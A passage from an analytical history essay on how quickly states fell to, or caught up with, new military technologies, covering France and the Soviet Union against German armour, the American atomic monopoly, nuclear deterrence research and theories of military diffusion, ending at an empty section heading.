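The Germans were surprised too. Guderian later wrote that the success at Sedan had struck him "almost as a miracle". On 17 May, when the French front had already broken, Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that Hitler was "terribly nervous" and wanted to slow the advance. "Blitzkrieg", or lightning war, became the popular name for the German method, but the planners hardly used the word and did not expect such a quick victory.

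Robinson argues that French doctrine was sound. It called for one force to seal off a breach and another to counterattack, and the Red Army and the Americans later defeated German offensives this way. At Gembloux in Belgium, on 14 and 15 May, French infantry and artillery stopped two panzer divisions. In Robinson's view, France lost because Gamelin broke the army's rules by committing his reserve before he knew where the main attack would come.

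Gembloux is good evidence that the French could stop tanks, but the Germans attacked head-on there, before their supporting infantry arrived. The battle doesn't show that French commanders could have dealt with panzer divisions moving behind their lines. A reserve at Reims would have depended on the same slow headquarters, and the French counterattacks at Sedan came late.

Still, the reserve might have made a large difference, since a single company delayed a panzer division's tanks at Chagny. Doughty thinks losing one day could have been disastrous for the Germans, though he believes they would probably still have won, with heavier losses. The gamble explanation is right that France did not have to fall in May, but Krepinevich better explains why the Germans could exploit Gamelin's mistake before he could correct it.

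### The Soviet Union in 1941

Britain's army lost in the same campaign, but the English Channel protected Britain from the panzer divisions. The Soviet Union had a long land border with German-held territory, and on 22 June 1941 more than three million German and allied troops crossed it.

The Germans used much the same methods as in France, on a larger scale. Their panzer groups broke through the front and met behind the Soviet armies, trapping hundreds of thousands of men at a time. They captured over 600,000 near Kiev in September and another 685,000 on the way to Moscow in October. Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, puts Soviet losses at 2.8 million men or more by 1 October and another 1.6 million by the end of the year. The Red Army had about 5.5 million men in June.

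Stalin's high command also made serious mistakes. It repeatedly ordered counterattacks that the army could not carry out, and a failed offensive near Smolensk left the road to Moscow weakly defended. France had lost its best armies and most of its chance of holding out after misplacing one reserve, but the Soviet Union survived several larger defeats.

The Soviet Union survived the German invasion of 1941 partly because it could still call up so many trained men. German planners had expected the campaign to take eleven to fourteen weeks, and on 3 July Halder wrote that Germany had practically won. But the Soviets had called up 5.3 million more men by 1 July, as Megargee recounts in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, and had formed 144 new divisions by 1 August. On 11 August, Halder complained that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Many of the new divisions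 were poorly equipped and led, but the Germans still had to fight them.

The Soviet Union also had room to retreat. By December the Germans had advanced 760 miles, compared with 500 in the whole 1940 campaign, and still had not taken Moscow or Leningrad. Their supply trucks covered long distances on bad roads, and 25 to 30 percent of their transport vehicles were out of action after the first month. Most of the infantry was on foot and fell behind the tanks.

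A fourteen-week campaign starting on 22 June would have ended in late September. The autumn rains began in October and turned the roads to mud, which stopped the German advance for weeks. By early November the average panzer division was at 35 percent of its strength. The Red Army counterattacked in December and drove the Germans back from Moscow.

Factories mattered more as the war went on. The Soviets moved 1,523 large enterprises to safer regions in 1941 and 1942 with little prewar planning, according to Michigan State University's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*. Soviet industry made 4,177 tanks in the second half of 1941, more than Germany made in the entire year, according to figures on Weapons and Warfare. By the end of March 1942 it was making nearly 2,000 a month. Harrison, in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, attributes the Soviet advantage over Germany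 in weapons production to mass production, since the two countries had started with similar resources. Many of the relocated factories needed time to restart, so they contributed less to saving Moscow than to the fighting of 1942.

Politics also differed between France and the Soviet Union. Hitler offered France an armistice that left a French government in place at Vichy, which gave French leaders who thought the war was lost a reason to accept. In the east he planned a war of extermination, as he told his generals in March 1941, so Soviet leaders and soldiers had much less to gain by giving up. But Harrison argues in *Industry and the Economy* (2008) that willingness to fight on without supplies, as many Soviet soldiers did in late 1941, would have led only to a glorious defeat.

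All this gave the Red Army time to learn. In July 1941 it began breaking up its large mechanized corps, which its officers could not yet manage, into smaller units. It formed larger tank units again in 1942, and Davie, in *Mechanized Corps*, dates the first trial of a tank army to July of that year. In November, Soviet tank forces broke through weaker Romanian troops on both sides of Stalingrad and surrounded a German army there. The Red Army had taken seventeen months from the German invasion to use Germany's methods successfully on that scale, over a year longer than France had lasted.

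## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Only the United States had the atomic bomb for the four years the Soviet Union needed to match it, which was much longer than the Soviet Union had needed to learn Germany's methods of tank warfare. The bomb was the most destructive weapon yet made, and it seemed to take effect almost immediately, since Japan surrendered nine days after the first one fell on Hiroshima. But during the monopoly the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

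### Japan in the summer of 1945

Japan was close to defeat before Hiroshima. By July 1945 its industrial output was about 40 percent of the 1944 peak, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official 1946 study. American bombers had attacked 66 cities and destroyed about 40 percent of their built-up area. The average person in Japan was eating 1,680 calories a day, down from about 2,000 before the war. The Navy's *US Navy at War* points out that Japan had lost its fleet and most of its merchant shipping, though its armies were still intact.

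Ordinary bombing had already caused physical destruction on the scale of the atomic bombs, but an atomic bomb allowed a single aircraft to do it. A fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had burned fifteen square miles, compared with six for the two atomic bombs together. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 conventional bombers could have caused the damage at Hiroshima.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Few historians now rely on this judgement. Barton Bernstein showed that the Survey's own evidence did not support it. Japan's leaders knew how badly the war was going, but they planned to inflict so many casualties during the first American landing that the United States would negotiate.

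### The bombs or the Soviet attack

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria early on 9 August, and the United States dropped a second atomic bomb on Nagasaki a few hours later. That night the emperor, Hirohito, told his divided government to surrender on condition that he kept his position.

The historian Richard Frank makes the case for the bombs in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009). Eight men controlled Japan's decision to surrender, and Frank finds no record that any of them proposed terms before Hiroshima. In explaining the decision, the emperor cited unrest at home, weak defences against invasion and the destruction from atomic and conventional bombing. His broadcast of 15 August mentioned the new bomb but not the Soviet Union.

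Two days later the emperor gave the armed forces a different explanation, which mentioned the Soviet attack and left out the bomb. Frank thinks the emperor worded this explanation for commanders overseas. Two of these commanders, who together controlled at least a quarter of Japan's troops, had said they would not surrender. The Soviet army threatened them, while atomic bombs did not. In Frank's view, the bombs produced the decision to surrender, and the Soviet attack helped get the army to obey it.

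Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japan had been hoping that Moscow would mediate a peace, and on 7 August the foreign minister was still urging his ambassador there to get an answer. The attack ended that hope and gave Japan's leaders a reason to surrender quickly to the Americans, before the Soviets could take the northern island of Hokkaido and demand a say in the emperor's future. Hasegawa adds that the only account of the emperor mentioning the bomb at the meeting on the night of 9–10 August comes from an officer who was not there.

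The telegram to Moscow is strong evidence that Hiroshima alone had not changed Japan's policy by 7 August. Hasegawa's other main point, that the ruling council met only after the Soviet attack, is weaker because the prime minister's secretary had already been arranging a meeting for that morning. Hasegawa also thinks the two bombs alone would not have ended the war, but admits he cannot say what a third or fourth would have done. The army's deputy chief of staff told American interrogators in 1949 that he could not say whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack had mattered more, because they came so close together.

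On either view, when the bombs fell Japan was already under blockade, could not defend its cities against air attack and had no way to strike back at the United States, so it was a much easier target than the Soviet Union.

### A small arsenal

The United States had few bombs for most of the monopoly. These are the official figures, which the Department of Energy (1993) released long afterwards:

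| Year | American warheads | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

In September 1945, air force planners estimated that a war with the Soviet Union would take at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought these numbers were too high. The United States did not reach the lower figure until 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

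The early bombs were also hard to use. Each weighed about five tons, and a team of nearly forty men took about two days to assemble one. As late as 1948, only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry them, and the planes would have needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

Hardly anyone knew how small the arsenal was. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic weapons, asked in a speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him as saying that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, called spending money on rebuilding Western Europe instead of on American forces "a calculated risk". He counted on sea power, industry and the bomb to offset it, according to American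 Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

### What an atomic offensive would have done

In May 1949 six officers from the army, navy and air force assessed the planned attack, an offensive against 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), they estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They expected the oil industry to suffer most.

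The Harmon Report, a 1949 US military study of a planned atomic offensive against the Soviet Union, predicted that the bombing would not make the Soviets surrender. For most Soviet citizens, it would confirm their government's propaganda and increase their will to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East at first, but fuel shortages would weaken it later.

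Even these estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The officers had instructions to leave the chances of delivery to another study. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted the conclusions, but warned that the predictions about Soviet morale were only informed opinion.

Recent events gave some reason to believe those predictions. The Soviet Union had kept fighting after its enormous losses in 1941, and most of Hiroshima's industry had survived the atomic bomb. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that the large factories on the edge of the city, which made 74 percent of its industrial output, were almost undamaged, and that trains were running through the city again within two days.

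Harmon and his colleagues thought nothing else could do as much damage as quickly as the atomic bomb, and they wanted as many bombs as possible ready for use. But they saw the atomic offensive as the opening of a long war, which other forces would have to win.

### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended. Early in 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would stop any country it did not fully trust from making atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's facilities if necessary. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

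They reasoned that the Soviet Union was hostile and would eventually get the bomb, and that a war after that would kill far more people in the West. If war was likely anyway, it was better to fight while only one side had the bomb. This argument assumes that war was likely and that the United States could win reasonably quickly. The Harmon committee's findings undercut the second assumption. An attack might also have led Soviet troops to occupy the Western European allies that the United States was trying to protect. Even if it won, the United States would have had to occupy or somehow control a vast, ruined country, and it had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

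American leaders also doubted that war was inevitable. They expected economic aid and alliances to contain the Soviet Union, and most thought they had years before it could build a bomb. Many found the idea of starting a war repugnant. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war on moral and practical grounds.

The idea of preventive war was more popular after the monopoly ended, when the danger seemed closer. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the air force suspended the head of its war college for talking about bombing Soviet atomic sites, and Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

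### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Groves had thought the Soviets might need twenty years. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

Espionage is the best-known reason the Soviet Union built a bomb so quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved one or two years. Soviet scientists learned from it which design would work, but they still had to produce the plutonium, which had also been one of the hardest and most expensive parts of the American project.

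The Soviet Union needed uranium to make plutonium, and in 1945 it had very little. Soviet teams found more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, which one participant said saved about a year. Mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia later provided much more. Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge and gave the project first claim on labour and materials while much of the country was still in ruins. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on it, including many prisoners. The first reactor for making plutonium in quantity started up in June 1948, fourteen months before the first Soviet bomb test.

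The gap was shorter for thermonuclear weapons, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The United States tested a fusion device of about ten megatons in November 1952, but it weighed over 80 tons and no aircraft could carry it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry, but it was much less powerful and got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union dropped a true two-stage thermonuclear bomb, the type both countries came to rely on, in November 1955. The gap was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test we count.

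The Soviet Union's first successful test did not give it a useful arsenal. By outside estimates, it had about five bombs in 1950, when the United States had 299, and its best bomber could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight. American intelligence agencies began work in October 1949 on an *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, and several years later officials were still assessing how much damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States. The Soviet Union matched the first American bomb in four years but took more than ten to build a force that could reliably survive an American attack.

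### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Its enemy then cannot win by striking first, however large the enemy's arsenal. The weaker side needs only enough surviving weapons to destroy a few of the stronger side's cities, since few political aims would justify that loss.

If a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6 percent. Even at 99 percent per weapon, that chance is only about 37 percent.

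The assumption of independence matters because all the weapons could fail together if one discovery revealed every hiding place or one attack cut off every launch order. Countries therefore use different kinds of protection, such as submarines, underground silos and mobile launchers. Some people think AI could defeat several of these at once.

The Soviet Union had no such security in the early 1950s, when most of its weapons depended on a small number of airfields. It gained much more in the 1960s as it built more missiles and put some in silos and on submarines. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. By then the United States had about 180 times as many warheads as in 1949 but was far more vulnerable to attack.

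### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which uses a threat to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which uses a threat to make an opponent give something up. The Berlin blockade tested both. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, but he did not lift the blockade either. He lifted it the following May, after the airlift had proved able to sustain West Berlin.

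In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, in each case one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force, in words or through actions such as moving troops. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger used force.

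In the book's dataset of 210 threats, nuclear states succeeded only ten times, or in about a fifth of their attempts. States without nuclear weapons succeeded in about a third of theirs. The two groups faced different opponents and wanted different things, so the gap does not mean that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to allow for these differences in statistical tests and found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states. They argue that compellent threats work when a state can seize what it wants or punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking territory, and using them would do the state serious political damage.

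Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis, and defended the result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva as "strong and unambiguous". The two studies measured different things, because Kroenig used an older dataset of international crises which, as *Militarized Compellent Threats* notes, does not separate compellence from deterrence. Some of his winners may only have stopped an opponent from acting.

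Other critics doubt that success rates can settle the question. Another post on Duck of Minerva notes that conventional military strength did not predict success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data either. Bargaining theory can explain this, because a strong state may demand more until its threats fail about as often as anyone else's. Nuclear states could do the same, so nuclear weapons could bring real gains without raising the success rate. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Dan Reiter adds that the record contains only 19 open nuclear threats. He compares most of the other cases to a traffic officer directing cars, whose gun probably doesn't affect whether drivers obey.

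Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate over nuclear threats neglect how states get into crises. A state that expects to lose will often concede early or avoid the dispute. The remaining crises are mostly between states fairly well matched in strength and commitment, so neither side's weapons predict the winner. This reasoning doesn't apply when a threat takes its target by surprise, because the target has had no chance to avoid the dispute.

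Keir Lieber and Daryl Press question whether a second-strike capability is as secure as many scholars assume. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they argue that such a capability is hard to build and that an opponent can undermine it later. More accurate missiles and better sensors have made it easier to find and destroy an enemy's weapons. On this view, countries keep competing for nuclear advantage because a large enough one could matter a great deal.

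This is consistent with the finding that ordinary nuclear threats usually fail. Most of the threats in the data concerned disputes in which nobody expected a nuclear war, and hardly any came from a state that could have disarmed a nuclear rival. The United States came closest to that position before 1949, but it had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union quickly and made few open nuclear demands. There is therefore little evidence of what a state with a large arsenal and a real monopoly could extract through threats.

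### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Dreadnoughts and tanks spread much faster among countries that could afford them.

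Cost only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany could afford them but have none, while Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor. The basic science has been public for decades, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium are still difficult to make, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Other governments therefore have years to respond. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

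American protection also made the bomb less necessary for many allies. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programmes, using their dependence on that protection as leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections and a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union usually agreed that their own allies should not build nuclear weapons. The Brussels Act, by contrast, had failed to keep rifles out of Ethiopia because some of the suppliers wanted Menelik to have them.

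## What predicted the speed across the cases

Each score in the table runs from 0 to 2, and a higher score means the factor hurt the power under attack more. Italics mark powers that survived the weapon or held out much longer than others. A dash means the factor did not apply, and a question mark means the evidence is too thin for a score.

| Power | Preparation | Defeat | Catch-up | Outcome | Gap | No access | Cost | Reorganizing | Division | Exposure | Surprise | Aims |
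|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Normandy, 1449–50 | about 100 years | 1 year | not in time | destroyed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mamluks, 1516–17 | about 65 years | 8 months | not in time | destroyed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *Safavids, 1514* | about 65 years | none | 14 years | lost land, survived | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Aztecs, 1519–21 | centuries | 28 months | not in time | destroyed | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
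| Incas, 1532–33 | centuries | 1 year | not in time | destroyed | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *Mapuche* | centuries | none | unclear | largely independent | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | ? | 0 | ? | 2 |
| Tokugawa shogunate, 1853–68 | 17 years | 3 months | not in time | regime fell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *Qing China, 1839–42* | 17 years | none | about 40 years | lost the war, kept the throne | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
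| Qing China, 1894–95 | 17 years | 9 months | had the ships | lost leading position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Britain, 1858–64* | 5 years | none | 14 months | adapted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ndebele, 1893 | under 10 years | 10 days | not in time | destroyed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mahdists, 1896–99 | under 10 years | 27 months | not in time | destroyed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
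| Sokoto, 1903 | under 10 years | 6½ weeks | not in time | lost independence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *Ethiopia, 1895–96* | under 10 years | none | had the rifles | won | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Samori Touré, 1882–98* | under 10 years | 16 years | partial | destroyed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| France, 1940 | 24 years | 6 weeks | not in time | lost regime | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
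| *Soviet Union, 1941* | 24 years | none | 17 months | survived | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan, 1945 | none | 9 days | not in time | surrendered | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Soviet Union, 1945–49* | none | none | 4 years | survived | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The scores follow these rules:

- **Gap** is the size of the technical advantage: 2 if the defender had nothing comparable to the attacker's main weapon, 1 if it had fewer or worse ones, 0 if the two sides' equipment was roughly equal.
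- **No access** is 2 if the defender had no way to get the weapon, 1 if its supply was small or unreliable, 0 if it could buy or make what it needed.
- **Cost** is 2 if the weapon was beyond the state's means, 1 if it was a strain, 0 if it was affordable.
- **Reorganizing** is 2 if using the weapon well took a different kind of army or government, 1 if it took new units or training, 0 if the weapon fitted into existing units.
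- **Division** is 2 if important subjects or commanders turned against the ruler, 1 for lesser splits, 0 if the state held together.
- **Exposure** is 2 if one campaign could reach and hold the political centre, 1 if that was difficult, 0 if the attacker could not do it.
- **Surprise** is 2 if the main attack came within two years of a demonstration that the defender could have known about, 1 if it came within ten, 0 if it came later.
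- **Aims** is 2 for conquest, 1 for a new regime or a large loss of territory or independence, 0 for a treaty or diplomatic pressure.

The preparation time for the Mamluks and Safavids runs from the first Ottoman wagon fort in 1448 to the battle of Chaldiran. Japan's nine days run from the bombing of Hiroshima, by which time Japan had nearly lost the war. All the scores are judgements made with hindsight, and a specialist in any of these wars could reasonably change several by a point.

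### A wide technical gap is a poor predictor

The fairest comparisons are between powers that faced much the same weapon. There are six such pairs: the Mamluks and the Safavids, the Incas and the Mapuche, the shogunate and Qing China in 1839–42, Sokoto and Ethiopia, France and the Soviet Union in 1941, and Japan and the Soviet Union after 1945. If a factor mattered, the power that fell should usually score higher on it.

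Sokoto and Ethiopia were the only pair in which the power that fell, Sokoto, faced a wider technical gap than the one that survived. In three pairs, the gap was the same for both powers. In the other two, the Safavids survived a wider gap than the one that helped bring down the Mamluks, and the Qing survived a wider gap than the one that helped bring down the shogunate.

Access is a somewhat better predictor. The power that fell had worse access in three pairs and equal access in two. In the sixth, the shogunate fell although it could buy Western rifles, while the Qing kept the throne without being able to get steamers. Division predicts which power fell in all five pairs that have a score, and exposure does so in all six. Surprise does not predict it in any pair. The shogunate had a quarter of a century to think about what steamers had done in China, and the Soviet Union was attacked about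 a year after France fell.

These results depend on which cases are paired. If Ethiopia is paired with the Ndebele kingdom instead of Sokoto, internal division no longer distinguishes the two, because the Ndebele stayed united and still lost their capital in ten days. Theirs was a small kingdom facing an army it could neither match nor avoid.

Division also seems to affect whether a power falls more than how fast it falls. The Aztecs' subjects and neighbours fought against them in huge numbers, but the conquest took 28 months. Exposure is more closely linked to speed. The five quickest defeats were those of Japan, the Ndebele, France, Sokoto and the shogunate, which all have the top score for exposure. Samori, who lasted longest among those who fell, has the lowest. The technical gap shows no such pattern. France fell in six weeks with equipment about as good as Germany's, and the Mahdists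 lasted more than two years against an army that outgunned them completely.

Time to adapt looks like an even better predictor, but this is close to true by definition, since a power that falls in eight months has only eight months to adapt. The Safavids, Britain and the Soviet Union all had time to catch up, and all survived. How much time a power had depended mostly on other things, such as distance, the attacker's limited aims, or a mutiny in the attacker's army. Time was also not enough on its own. The Qing had half a century after their first defeat by steamers and still lost to Japan.

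### Cost, reorganization and how to measure flexibility

Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity is about how innovations spread, so it applies more directly to catch-up time than to defeat time. It compares the money and reorganization that a new way of fighting requires with what a state can supply. According to the publisher's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, expensive innovations favour rich states, while innovations that require major changes in doctrine and organization favour smaller, more flexible states and make conflict more likely.

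States that cannot meet the financial and organizational demands of a new technology have other options. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganization, and the Strategic Studies Quarterly review describes how most navies countered them with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than build their own. Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as expensive but fairly easy to fit into existing forces. A state can also pay for a nuclear programme gradually and still gain a significant capability, which is not true of a battleship.

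The theory works well for Britain, which was rich and could put ironclads into its existing squadrons. It also fits France in 1940, which could afford tanks but had not reorganized to use them as Germany had, and the Mamluks, who had guns but too few infantry to fire them. It works less well for Ethiopia, because it concerns the buyer's capacity and largely leaves out the supplier's politics. Menelik was much poorer than his European opponents, but he got modern rifles because rival governments wanted him to have them. The theory also does not explain which powers survive until they adapt, as the Safavids did.

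Another difficulty is that two powers facing the same weapon have to meet much the same demands, and the scores for reorganizing are equal in five of the six pairs. Any difference between them must come from how flexible each state was, which is hard to measure without looking at the result. We cannot call the French army inflexible because it lost in 1940 and then use its inflexibility to explain the loss.

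Horowitz tried to avoid this circularity by using age as a sign of rigidity in a study of 233 terrorist groups. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take up suicide bombing, while al-Qaeda did. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he calculated age by subtracting the founding year from 2006, even for groups that no longer existed. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counts as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their youth explains little about why they adopted it if they formed with suicide bombing already in mind, as they may have.

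Horowitz replies that the important distinction is whether a group existed before 1981, when he says suicide bombing began, because older groups already had settled habits. The Gillis argue that this measures how much suicide bombing a group had seen, rather than how flexible it was, and suggest size as a better measure. They also tried to control for motive, since they reason that groups facing armies with more armoured vehicles have more reason to use suicide attacks. With that control, Horowitz's main variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz doubts the control because most suicide bombers attack fixed targets rather than tanks.

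The Gillis' objections weaken the statistical support for the half of Horowitz's theory that matters most for France and the Mamluks. The objections do not undermine what he says about battleships, and the Gillis do not deny that organization affects the spread of innovations in general. Age would be a poor measure for states in any case, since the Royal Navy was old but adapted quickly, and the Mahdist state was about fifteen years old when it fell.

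### Do advantages last less long than they used to?

Biddle (2004), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas*, writes that realist theorists of international relations, who see competition for security as the main force in world politics, expect military methods to spread fast because states that fall behind may not survive. Krepinevich argues in *The National Interest* that the process has sped up. Early leads could last a long time. France was slow to answer the English archers of the fourteenth century, and Europe's other armies needed at least a decade to compete with Napoleon's. But in the last two centuries, he says, nobody has kept a monopoly for long against major powers that could afford the technology and knew how to use it.

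The catch-up times only partly support this claim. Britain answered the *Gloire* in 14 months, Germany matched the *Dreadnought* in about three years, and the Soviet Union used Germany's methods on a large scale after 17 months and tested an atomic bomb after four years. The Safavids took longer than any of these, at 14 years. But the Ottomans copied the wagon fort in about five years in the 1440s, little longer than the Soviet Union took to test a bomb, and China needed about forty years to acquire a modern steam fleet. Catch-up times therefore did not fall steadily. The cases support the narrower claim that industrial great powers caught up quickly with one another between 1858 and 1949.

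Krepinevich also says that being first does not guarantee staying ahead, and the evidence for this claim is good. The United States led in aircraft in the early 1900s but had fallen behind several European countries by the time it entered the First World War. Soviet designers based one of the best tanks of the Second World War partly on an American design from the 1920s, while the US Army fought mostly with an inferior tank. Germany's lead in 1940, however, needed to last only the six weeks it took to defeat France.

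Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become harder since Krepinevich's examples. Their first reason is that more can go wrong in a modern weapon. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 needed 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

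Complexity hurts the imitator in two ways. First, a country needs laboratories, test facilities and specialized factories before it can use a foreign design. The Soviet Union got information on quiet American submarine propellers through a spy ring, but its milling machines were not precise enough to make them. Second, much of the knowledge is tacit, so engineers learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. Even the United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left.

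The Gillis test the argument by comparing Germany's dreadnoughts with China's stealth fighters. Germany had little access to British know-how, and Admiral Tirpitz had held back research on turbines because he feared higher costs. Its battleships still matched Britain's within three to five years. At Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 percent of British ones. China had foreign investment, cyber espionage and a military budget that had grown by 920 percent, but by their account its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 twenty years after the programme began.

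They designed the comparison as a hard test of their own theory, since China had many advantages that Germany lacked. But it covers only two cases, and the Chinese one was unfinished when they wrote. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) reports that China has since entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. If the main obstacle is a country's own technological base, that obstacle is probably smaller for China now than in 2019.

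The atomic bomb is a difficult case for the Gillis' theory that complexity makes weapons hard to copy. It was one of the most demanding weapons of its time, yet the Soviet Union copied it within four years, with help from spies. The Gillis can fairly reply that weapons in 1949 were less complex than they later became, and that the Soviet Union still had to build its own plutonium industry. Ethiopia falls outside the theory because Menelik bought his rifles and did not need to know how to make them. Difficulty of copying also cannot explain the fall of France, which already had tanks.

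A rival may also be able to counter a weapon without copying it. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) pointed out that an anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars or less, while a new American carrier costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli agreed that counters are often much cheaper, but replied that China was also building carriers and fighters, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough. His reply is a good reason to expect a slow race for carriers and stealth fighters, but a rival can also catch up by fielding a counter, which may take much less time.

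Others expect software to spread quickly. In a 1999 article on military innovation and its spread, Emily Goldman and Richard Andres argued that computing could spread between countries faster than industrial weapons because it needs less capital and no huge industrial base. The Gillis reply that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons. Both can be right, since a program that is useful by itself is much easier to copy than one that has to run a particular aircraft.

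### Slow technologies and sudden defeats

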